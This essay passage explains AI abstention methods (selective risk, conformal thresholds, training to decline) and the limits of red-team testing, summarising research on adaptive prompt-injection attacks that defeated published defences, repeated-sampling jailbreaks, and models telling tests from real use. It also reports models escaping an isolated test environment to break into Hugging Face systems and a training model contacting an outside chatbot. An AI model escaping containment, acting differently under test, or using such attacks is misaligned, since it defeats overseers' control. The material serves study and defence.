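Their remedy is to state in each question the penalty for a wrong answer. In an experiment for the 2026 article, four leading models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a check, in which the model wrote two answers and declined if they disagreed. Every model made fewer mistakes with the check but also gave fewer right answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a company that cared about its accuracy ranking would have a reason to leave the check out. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 point for a mistake, the check raised all four models' scores, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

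Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty. The shop could put one in its agent's instructions, but it would still need to check whether the agent declined at the right times.

### Coverage and selective risk

An error count, like an attack success rate, means little if a system can improve it by refusing everything. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the term "selective classification" for systems that may decline to answer, and studied the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system gets *C* questions right and *E* wrong out of *N*, its coverage is (*C* + *E*)/*N* and its selective risk is *E*/(*C* + *E*).

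Suppose the shop's agent receives 1,000 questions. It is 95% confident about 600 of them, 70% confident about 300 and 30% confident about 100, and these figures match how often it is right. If it answers everything, it will make 30 + 90 + 70 = 190 errors. The last two columns show the total score when a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns *c* and an error earns 0.

| The agent answers | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Score if *c* = 0.5 | Score if *c* = 0.8 |
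|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 810 | 190 | 100% | 19% | 810 | 810 |
| Above 50% confidence | 780 | 120 | 90% | 13.3% | 830 | 860 |
| Above 80% confidence | 570 | 30 | 60% | 5% | 770 | 890 |

Answering only above 80% confidence prevents 160 errors, but the agent also withholds 240 correct answers. This is worth it if *c* is 0.8. If *c* is 0.5, the shop does better by letting the agent also answer the 300 questions in the middle group.

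The shop can predict all these errors from the confidence figures, without marking any answers. Similarly, Chow showed in 1970 that a system's error rate can be calculated directly from how often it declines. But this works only if the confidence figures are accurate.

Many organisations can't easily quantify the loss from declining to answer. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), this is why El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the trade-off without assigning explicit losses. An owner can instead set a limit on selective risk and have the system answer as many questions as possible within it. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a way to do this with an already trained network. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted an answer as correct if the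 right label was among the network's top five guesses. The method could guarantee a 2% error rate, with 99.9% probability, while the network answered almost 60% of the test cases.

An owner can also fix the coverage and minimise the errors. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv train the network and its reject option together for a coverage that the user chooses. This might suit the shop, which knows how many questions its clerks can handle. If they have time for 400 out of every 1,000, the agent has to answer the other 600, and the shop wants those to be the ones the agent is most likely to get right.

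### When the confidence figures are wrong

Suppose the 100 hardest questions are all about mattresses, which the shop has just started selling. The agent still gets 30% of them right, but it now reports 95% confidence because they look like ordinary questions about returns. With the threshold at 80%, it answers 700 questions and gets 100 wrong, a selective risk of 14.3% rather than the 5% implied by its reported confidence. The shop will see only that its agent is handling more questions than before.

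Raising the threshold wouldn't help. The mattress questions have the same score as the 600 questions that the agent usually gets right, so any threshold that excludes them would exclude those 600 too.

Other mistakes are easier to correct. Suppose the agent reports 99%, 90% and 60% for the three original groups, when the true figures are 95%, 70% and 30%. At a threshold of 80%, it will answer 900 questions and get 120 wrong, but the groups are still in the right order. If the shop marks a sample of answers, it will find that those scored at 90% are right only 70% of the time, and it can adjust the scores. This adjustment, called calibration, changes what the scores mean but usually not how the answers rank.

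How well an agent ranks its answers by confidence limits what any threshold can achieve. With a perfect ranking, all 810 right answers would rank above the 190 wrong ones, and the agent could answer 81% of the questions without error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures how far real models fall short of this ideal at each level of coverage. It also warns that even the strongest formal guarantees give limited guidance to people working with finite data and imperfect models.

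Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that exact probabilities are impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and recommends a separate threshold for each class of data. The shop could set a higher threshold for mattresses, for example, but only after noticing that its agent was overconfident about them.

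### A selector over a fixed model

One way to get better confidence figures is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate component, called a selector, to judge its answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba.

Terven and colleagues began with a low-compute method as a baseline. The model wrote a short answer to a trivia question and was then prompted to judge whether that answer was true or false. The difference between its scores for the words "True" and "False" measured its confidence. The researchers used 500 other questions with known answers to convert this measure into a probability. The system showed an answer only if its probability was above a chosen threshold.

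To build the selector, Terven and colleagues had the model write four answers to each of 2,000 training questions. A program marked all 8,000 answers by comparing them with a list of accepted ones. The researchers then trained an add-on to a copy of the model to predict the mark from the question and answer alone. They calibrated its scores on the same 500 questions, and the system again showed only the answers that passed the threshold.

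They tested both versions on 2,000 new trivia questions from TriviaQA, at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Averaged over the two thresholds, the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% with the filter to 30.9% with the selector. The error rate among those answers, pooled over both thresholds, fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. At 65%, both versions answered about two-fifths of the questions, but the selector reduced the error rate from 23.0% to 16.2%. At 85%, the filter let through only two answers, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions with an error rate of 11.3%.

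The selector's advantage came from better ranking. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the selector scored the right one higher 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the filter. Terven and colleagues also used the 8,000 marked answers to adjust the filter's scores, without letting it learn anything new about the questions, but this made almost no difference.

The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Terven and colleagues did not retrain or recalibrate it for these questions. At the 85% threshold, no more than about 15% of its answers should have been wrong, but the marking program rejected 33.8%. Across both thresholds, the selector scored better than the low-compute filter but slightly worse than a system that always declined.

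Some of those "errors" were correct answers in a form that the marking program didn't recognise. One person reviewed 150 responses with the help of ChatGPT and found 40 right answers that the program had marked wrong. With these corrected, the score on NQ-Open was so close to zero that the selector might have been slightly better or worse than always declining. The selector clearly helped on questions like those it had trained on, but there is no good evidence that it would help the shop with a new line of products.

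A selector suits a company that licenses its model and can't retrain it. The shop's clerks could mark a few thousand of the agent's old answers, and a developer could train a small separate model on them. In this study, three training runs took less than two hours in total on one machine. But each answer needs an extra check before the customer sees it, and someone has to keep marking new answers as the shop's products and policies change.

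### Conformal abstention

A selector's threshold has no guarantee for new questions. Conformal abstention adds one by using a set of past questions to choose the threshold, but the guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the old ones. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works with open-ended answers.

Suppose the shop collects 999 past questions with known answers and wants its agent to answer 60% of new ones. The agent answers all 999, and each answer gets an uncertainty score, such as its perplexity, which is higher when the model gave the words in the answer lower probabilities. The shop sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 600th as its threshold. The agent then gives its answer to a new question only if that answer's score is at or below the threshold.

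If the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 600 in 1,000 chance of falling at or below the threshold. In general, the shop chooses a share α of questions to decline and uses the score in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold, where *n* is the number of past questions. The chance that the agent answers is then at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). This guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are random.

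The shop cares more about how often the answers are right, and here the quality of the score matters. Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(right, given that the agent answers) = P(answers, given that it would be right) × P(right) / P(answers).

In the earlier example, the agent would get 810 of 1,000 questions (81%) right if it answered them all, and it keeps 570 of those right answers, or about 70.4%. It answers 60% of the questions, so the share of its answers that are right is 0.704 × 0.81 / 0.60 ≈ 0.95, which matches the selective risk of 5%. A confidence score that ranked right answers higher would let the agent keep more of them. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust the model's confidence by measuring how strongly its stored knowledge seems to shape an answer as the network computes it.

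A weak point of their correctness guarantee is that it uses the model's accuracy on past questions as if it were the true accuracy on all questions. With 999 past questions and an accuracy of 81%, the true accuracy could easily be two percentage points lower, which would reduce the 95% in the example to about 93%. The shop should treat the figure as an estimate and leave a margin.

Xu and colleagues contrast their guarantee with an earlier method by Yadkori and colleagues, which limits the chance that a system both answers and is wrong. The shop's agent gives 30 wrong answers in 1,000 questions, so it would satisfy a limit of 3%. An agent that answered only 30 of the 1,000 questions and got every one wrong would satisfy it too. A customer who has received an answer wants to know how likely it is to be right, and they can't learn that from this limit.

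Both kinds of guarantee assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new question in with the old ones would make no statistical difference. This might hold for the shop during an ordinary month, but not in the week it starts selling mattresses. It also fails when a fraudster looks for questions that the agent gets wrong with high confidence. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so the agent could answer 99% of sofa questions correctly but only 60% of lamp questions and still meet its target.

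Xu and colleagues tested their guarantees on simple factual questions with a small model from Google. Both held over a wide range of thresholds. Across six datasets, their full method averaged 75% accuracy on the questions the models answered, which was better than any rival method they tried but still left one answer in four wrong. A conformal threshold can provide guarantees for a weak model, but it doesn't make the model more capable.

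### Training a model to decline

Selectors and conformal thresholds act after the model has written its answer. Developers can also train the model itself to decline. In the simplest method, they ask the model many questions with known answers, keep the answers it gets right, replace the wrong ones with "I don't know", and train the model further on the result.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Purging the Gray Zone* that training a model to decline can go wrong when lucky guesses are labelled as things it knows and correct answers in an unexpected format are labelled as things it doesn't. These contradictory examples can lead the model to decline too often or to keep making things up. An and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether its answer would be right, and kept only the 25% of examples furthest from the classifier's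 dividing line. On TriviaQA, a combined measure of answering and declining well rose modestly for one version of Llama 3, from 74.4 to 77.1 out of 100.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need such labels, only a reward for each attempt. Arora and colleagues use a reward of 1 for success, *c* for declining and 0 for failure. A model that learned to maximise its average reward under this scheme would answer only when its chance of success was above *c*. In practice, the standard training method often fails to produce this behaviour.

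The standard method, called a policy gradient, makes the model more likely to repeat responses that earned more than average. Suppose the model solves 10% of problems early in training and the reward for declining, *c*, is 0.4. Attempting a problem earns only 0.1 on average, so the model learns to decline. This is sensible at first, because it can't yet solve much. But once it declines almost every time, nearly every response earns 0.4, so the method has hardly any differences in reward to learn from. The model then gets stuck before it has learned to solve the problems.

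Arora and colleagues saw this happen in a simple maze, where an agent could look for the exit or retreat to an easily reached safe square. A standard method soon taught the agent to retreat every time at every value of *c* they tried from 0.3 upwards, while at 0.1 the agent almost stopped retreating. Only a narrow range in between gave useful behaviour. Terven and colleagues had a related difficulty with Qwen3-14B. If the model answered on every attempt at a practice question, raising the penalty for errors lowered all its rewards by the same amount, so the differences between them stayed the same. Their reinforcement learning experiments gave no consistent improvement.

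The replacement objective, which Arora and colleagues call GracefulRL, uses logarithms. For each problem, training maximises

(1 − *c*) × log P(success) + *c* × log(1 − P(error)).

The new objective rewards only success when *c* is 0 and only avoiding errors when *c* is 1. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the objective keeps pushing the model towards success even when success is very rare. For example, if a simplified model declines 99% of the time, succeeds 0.5% of the time and fails the other 0.5%, the new objective with *c* at 0.4 pushes it towards success about 200 times as hard as the old one.

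The model attempts each problem several times, and a success counts for more when it is rare. Suppose that *c* is 0.8 and that, in 16 attempts, the model succeeds once, declines five times and makes ten errors. Six attempts avoided an error, so each decline receives a weight of 0.8/6, or about 0.13. The success receives that amount plus 0.2, or about 0.33, and errors receive nothing. The success therefore counts 2.5 times as much as a decline, compared with 1.25 times under the original rewards.

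Arora and colleagues tested the method on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on other mathematics problems and added a sentence to each one saying how careful to be. The boldest setting (*c* = 0) told the model always to attempt an answer, and the most cautious (*c* = 0.8) told it to avoid guessing. Moving from the boldest setting to the most cautious cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, because the model declined to answer most of the problems it would otherwise have got wrong. Success fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

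The result looks less impressive when measured by selective risk. The bold setting got 79.1% of the problems wrong, so it solved at most 20.9%, which means the cautious setting solved at most 17.8%. The cautious setting answered at most 26.7% of the problems, and at least a third of those answers were wrong. If errors were really as harmful as a *c* of 0.8 implies, the model would score at most about 76 points per 100 problems, less than the 80 that a program would score by always declining.

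The objective may explain part of this. Suppose a model can only attempt a problem or decline it, and each attempt has a fixed chance *q* of success. If *q* is at least *c*, the objective is highest when the model always attempts the problem, as the original rule requires. If *q* is lower, the original rule requires the model always to decline, but the new objective is highest when it attempts the problem (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) of the time. With *c* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.3, that is about 29%. These attempts help the model keep learning, but some would give customers wrong answers, which a developer could add a selector to catch.

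Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares and loses by hitting a hidden mine. The game is closer to an agent's work because moves cannot be undone and a good player must know when to stop. With no reward for stopping safely, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%, often near the end, when a risky move was its only chance of a reward. With *c* at 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Caution improved its play here, possibly because safer moves led to positions that were easier to solve.

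The method remains untested on long tasks, such as those given to coding agents. Arora and colleagues also say it can be hard to specify what a system should do when it gives up, and that the answer may differ greatly between fields. A model that can't solve a mathematics problem can write "I don't know" and leave everything as it was, but a shop's agent may already have cancelled the customer's order by the time it becomes unsure about the refund.

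## The case that testing cannot show a system to be safe

Suppose the furniture shop has repaired its refund agent, attacked it again and seen no failures in 2,000 conversations. It has also set a confidence threshold that kept errors to 5% on past questions. Sceptics accept both results for the cases the shop tried, but object when the owner concludes from them that the agent is safe to leave running.

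The argument is older than language models. Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. One wrongful refund proves that the agent can pay wrongful refunds, but two thousand correct refusals don't prove that it will handle the next message correctly, and customers can write far more messages than anyone could test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where they write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Several of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so this scepticism isn't confined to people outside the AI companies.

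### What a clean test rules out

A clean test does put a limit on the failure rate. If the agent fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would have been less than 5%. The last column applies the bound to the shop's 40,000 conversations a month.

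| Clean trials | Upper bound | Failures per million uses | Failures per month at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 1.2 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.04 |

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But 10,000 trials without a failure, five times as many as the shop ran, are still compatible with 300 failures per million uses. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise that upper bound to about 470 per million.

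Low rates are also less reassuring when someone can keep trying. Take a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, which is what GPT-Red managed when it tried to override a developer's instructions to GPT-5.6. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or 39%. With 5,000 attempts it is 92%.

At the upper bound on the attack success rate, the chance of *n* clean trials is 5%, so the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 95%. However many clean trials the shop runs, it can't rule out that an attacker making the same number of attempts would have a 95% chance of breaking the system, and an attacker with a script can make 10,000 attempts overnight.

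### Why attackers break the assumptions

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. The shop's 2,000 conversations were probably not independent. If its testers tried 40 tricks 50 times each, and a trick's success depends mostly on its wording, they effectively ran only 40 independent trials. If none of the tricks worked, the upper bound on the share of such tricks that work is about 7%, not 0.15%.

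The 3/*n* bound also depends on the test cases being a representative sample of the cases the system will handle in use. The shop can come close to this for ordinary questions by drawing conversations at random from last month's records, but those records can't include attacks that people have yet to invent.

Attackers violate both assumptions on purpose. They change each message in response to the last refusal, so their attempts are not independent, and they look for inputs that the testers missed. They also share what works. Their chance of success therefore depends on more than an agent's average failure rate. Two agents might each give way to 0.05% of attacks on average. Against the first, every attack works on average once in 2,000 tries. Against the second, one attack in 2,000 works every time and the others never do. Sending 1,000 randomly chosen attacks gives a 39% chance of success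 against either agent. Repeating one randomly chosen attack 1,000 times also gives a 39% chance against the first agent, but only a 0.05% chance against the second. Someone who has read on a forum which attack works will beat the second agent on the first try.

A test can also be unrepresentative because the model recognizes it as a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and they may behave differently as a result.

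### When two success rates are comparable

A shop choosing between two AI companies might not need proof of safety, only to know which model is harder to attack. The obvious way to find out is to compare published attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a buyer can often learn very little from such comparisons. The six, who all work at Microsoft, accept red teaming as a way to find flaws but object to the conclusions people draw from the success rates.

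An attack success rate can be treated as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. It estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, which has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have, how often each goal comes up, and what the attackers can do. The probability also depends on how the researchers combine several attempts at the same goal. Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are the same kind of thing. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately estimates its own probability.

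One of their examples fails the first condition. Researchers tested their own jailbreaking method and a rival method on the same version of Llama 2, and reported success rates of 89% and 31% respectively. For each harmful request, they collected 392 replies with their own method, eight under each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one for judging. They collected only one reply with the rival method. If each reply has only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). We therefore can't tell from the two success rates whether the 89% reflects a better method or just more tries.

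Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 plain requests, 50 times each, using no jailbreaking method but turning up the randomness of its replies. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best method scored 88% against that model, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so their results are only roughly comparable, but some of the sophisticated methods may have worked little better than repeating a plain request.

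The second condition often fails because of the judge, which is usually another language model. If α is the true success rate, the rate that researchers observe will on average be

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from both. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the observed success rates can still be 46% and 60%. This happens, for instance, if the judge recognizes 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes for the first system, but recognizes 90% and wrongly counts 30% for the second. A buyer would then pick the first system for no good reason. Researchers who know these error rates can correct the observed rates. For the first system, (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) gives the true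 rate of 50%. But researchers rarely report the judge's error rates for each system separately.

The test questions can also be flawed. Some of the 160 requests in that earlier comparison weren't harmful, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did. A model that answered the other nine would look unsafe in the results.

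### Defences that passed fixed tests

Suppose a seller of security filters meets both conditions. It runs the same list of attacks on the shop's agent with and without its filter, scores both runs the same way and finds that the filter stops 99% of the attacks. To test how far such results can be trusted, Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each one with methods adapted to it.

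Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes attacks, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to improve the next batch. One version trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write the attacks, and another had a model rewrite the most successful ones. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

Most of the defences failed against adaptive attacks. One defence repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the model on task. A fixed set of attacks got past it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore known prompt injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks resembled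 ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Another defence, which attackers weren't supposed to know about, ran each task twice and compared the actions. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about it and 95% of the time when they knew.

These rates don't estimate how likely a dishonest customer is to cheat the shop. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They allowed their attackers a great deal of computing power, and when they attacked filters they let the program see the filter's confidence score after each try. A customer sees only the agent's reply, and the shop might notice if he sent a thousand messages. However, the human competitors had much less feedback, and on a selected set of scenarios at least one of them succeeded in every scenario,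 while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

The results also date from 2025. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, only training against attacks that kept improving as the model learned gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training. OpenAI's later work with GPT-Red takes this approach, and GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red far better than earlier models did, though less well on material held out of its training. The 12 failures therefore show that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, since most of these defences had one, but they don't prove that every defence will fail.

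### What companies did with the results

Earlier sceptics worried more about how companies used red teaming than about the statistics. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises from the first years of chatbots, including those for Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4. They found no agreement on what red teaming was, who should do it or what to report. Some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce and left others unexplored. All six exercises uncovered harmful behaviour, but specific examples became public in only three, and none led a company to withhold its model.

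Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They didn't want companies to stop red teaming, which they call necessary but perhaps insufficient. In each of the six cases, testers had found problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that testers concentrate on technical flaws in models and neglect much of what computer security has learned over decades.

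The complaint about releases is now partly out of date. OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Evidence that can delay a product isn't just for show, although outsiders still can't tell how strong it was.

### Deciding with a bound

Supporters of testing can accept the arithmetic and reply that the shop needs to know whether its losses will stay within what the owner can afford, not whether the system will never fail. She can use the bound to work out how much testing to pay for. If she accepts 20 bad refunds a month, that is 0.05% of her 40,000 conversations. Setting 3/*n* equal to 0.0005 gives *n* = 6,000, so she needs 4,000 more clean trials in addition to the 2,000 she already has.

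This works for honest customers, whose questions she can sample from her records, but not for fraudsters, for the reasons above. It is also of little use where one failure would be a disaster or where the system is used an enormous number of times. A service that answers a billion messages a day could pass 10,000 trials without a failure and still produce 300,000 failures daily, and no company can run billions of trials before each release.

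### Forecasting rare failures

A much smaller test may provide information about rare failures. Ordinary scoring records only whether the model's reply was harmful, but a model that refuses a request may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying if someone sends the same words again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the researchers found that the maximum grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

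In a simplified version, suppose the shop's testers write 1,000 attack scripts, none of which works when they try it. They then estimate each script's elicitation probability, or its chance of working. The best script in 100 typically has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴), and the best in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance (10⁻³). Under the rule that Jones and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in the number of scripts shrinks the size of the exponent by the same factor. Here it shrank from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, which the testers can apply again to estimate the best script's chance in larger sets.

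| Number of scripts | Exponent | Chance that the best script works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

In the full method, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, gives a reason to expect the points to lie roughly on such a line.

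They tried this mainly by having one model write requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, then giving those requests to several versions of Claude. Their forecasts for the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, this fell to 72%. The average error over that range was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must have been far off. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries and not just the riskiest ones, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

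In most of these tests, the researchers directly calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single computation. A shop that licenses its model may have to estimate the probabilities by sending each script hundreds of times. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale, with 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

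The method addresses one of the sceptics' objections, that small tests can't reveal rare failures, but not another, because the small and large sets of queries came from the same source and the simulated attackers never adapted. The shop could forecast what will happen if 100,000 people try scripts like the ones its testers wrote, but not what will happen when someone invents a new kind. The forecasts also reached no further than about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular products handle billions of queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They suggest also running the method on live traffic, where the queries are real and the operator would get a warning from a rising maximum before the first failure.

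### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writer starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is small enough to check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the format partly because an explicit argument makes it easier for developers and outsiders to find the weak step. In a safety case, a test result is one piece of evidence among several, and the developer has to state what else must be true for the result to support the claim.

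*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Testers measure effort instead of a success rate. Experts write a set of harmful requests, each tester tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours spent. If the product bans suspicious accounts, the developer adds the time an attacker would need to get a new one. A quantitative model then combines these curves with experts' estimates of how long would-be attackers persist, and estimates the extra harm the product would cause.

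The developer releases the assistant only if that figure is below a threshold set in advance. The testers keep working after release, watching social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and the developer has to repair or restrict the assistant before the estimated risk reaches the threshold. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks from criminals when the price falls to what a novice might pay. These measures target jailbreaks that spread from one person to thousands.

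The developer in this example claims only that finding an attack takes more effort than nearly all attackers will put in, not that no attack exists. But the argument holds only if the test requests resemble what real attackers would ask, the testers are more able than the average novice and equally motivated, and the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. Clymer and colleagues list these as claims that need their own support, and sceptics doubt these same claims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but concedes that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

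The furniture shop can avoid some of these doubts by making its case depend less on the model. Suppose the refund tool pays at most 20 claims a month that have no matching record, each for no more than $100, and rejects the rest. The shop then can't lose more than $2,000 a month on such claims, whatever anyone writes to the agent. Its staff still have to test the tool, but it is a short program with a counter and two rules, so they can check every case. Dijkstra's objection is much weaker against the tool than against a language model.

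AI companies have only begun to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any large reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, shows how test results might inform decisions about who can use a model. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before employees can use the model in their normal work, and again before the public can. EconoTimes lists some of the evidence for these reviews: tests of whether the model behaves as intended, tests of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, alerts from employees' use and, for the most capable models, attacks by outsiders.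 A longer Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned from this that it couldn't rely on one layer of protection. The isolation failed again in September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor noticed within 15 minutes. Stopping the work took another two and a half hours, and a critic could fairly count that delay against the safety case.

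### Evidence that would settle the question

Companies could measure how well test results predict failures in use. Before each release, a company would write down the failure rate it expects for each kind of harm, with a 95% upper bound. After release, it would score a random sample of real conversations by the same rule, including those that nobody complained about, and measure how often the scoring was wrong, separately for the tests and for real use. If the bounds are sound, the true rate should exceed them no more than about one time in 20. If it exceeded them half the time, the sceptics would be right about the tests that companies actually run.

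Attacks need a separate comparison. A new team could attack the live product without warning its operators, and the company could compare how many hours the team needed with how many testers needed before release. The company could also record what share of successful real-world attacks were of a kind its testers had already found. A high share across many products would suggest that testers look for roughly the same weaknesses as attackers.

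The published evidence falls short of this. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against additional machine-written queries, not real use. One of OpenAI's tests comes closer. According to 日本時事新聞, it replays records of real programming work to see how a new model behaves. These records represent what employees ask for, but not what attackers will try.

Checking for rare failures takes a lot of work. At 300 failures per million, a random sample of 10,000 real conversations would contain three failures on average, but could easily contain anywhere from none to six. The shop can automatically compare every refund with its records, but its clerks would have to read tens of thousands of conversations to measure how often the agent invents a promise. The AI company may have replaced the model before they finish.

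## Whether a system can tell that it is beyond its knowledge

The furniture shop can't find every failure before its customers do, but it wouldn't need to if its agent could detect questions beyond its knowledge as they came in. To decline when unsure, a system needs a signal that tracks its likelihood of error, and designers who favor this approach can point to several that do much better than chance. Critics reply that these signals fail where the shop needs them most, as with the question about the unwrapped mattress.

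Part of the disagreement arises because people treat ignorance as a single problem, when an agent can be beyond its knowledge in at least four ways. It may lack a fact, such as a policy on unwrapped mattresses that a clerk knows but nobody added to the files. The question may be unanswerable as asked, as when a customer wants to know what delivery to his sister's flat will cost but doesn't say where she lives. The input may be unlike anything in the training data, such as an infrared photograph of a damp sofa. Or someone may have crafted the input to make the agent confident, for example by pasting in a numbered "returns policy" they made up.

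A signal that works for one of these may be useless for another. An agent could notice the missing address by reading the question carefully, but it couldn't tell that the pasted policy is forged that way.

### Questions that have no answer

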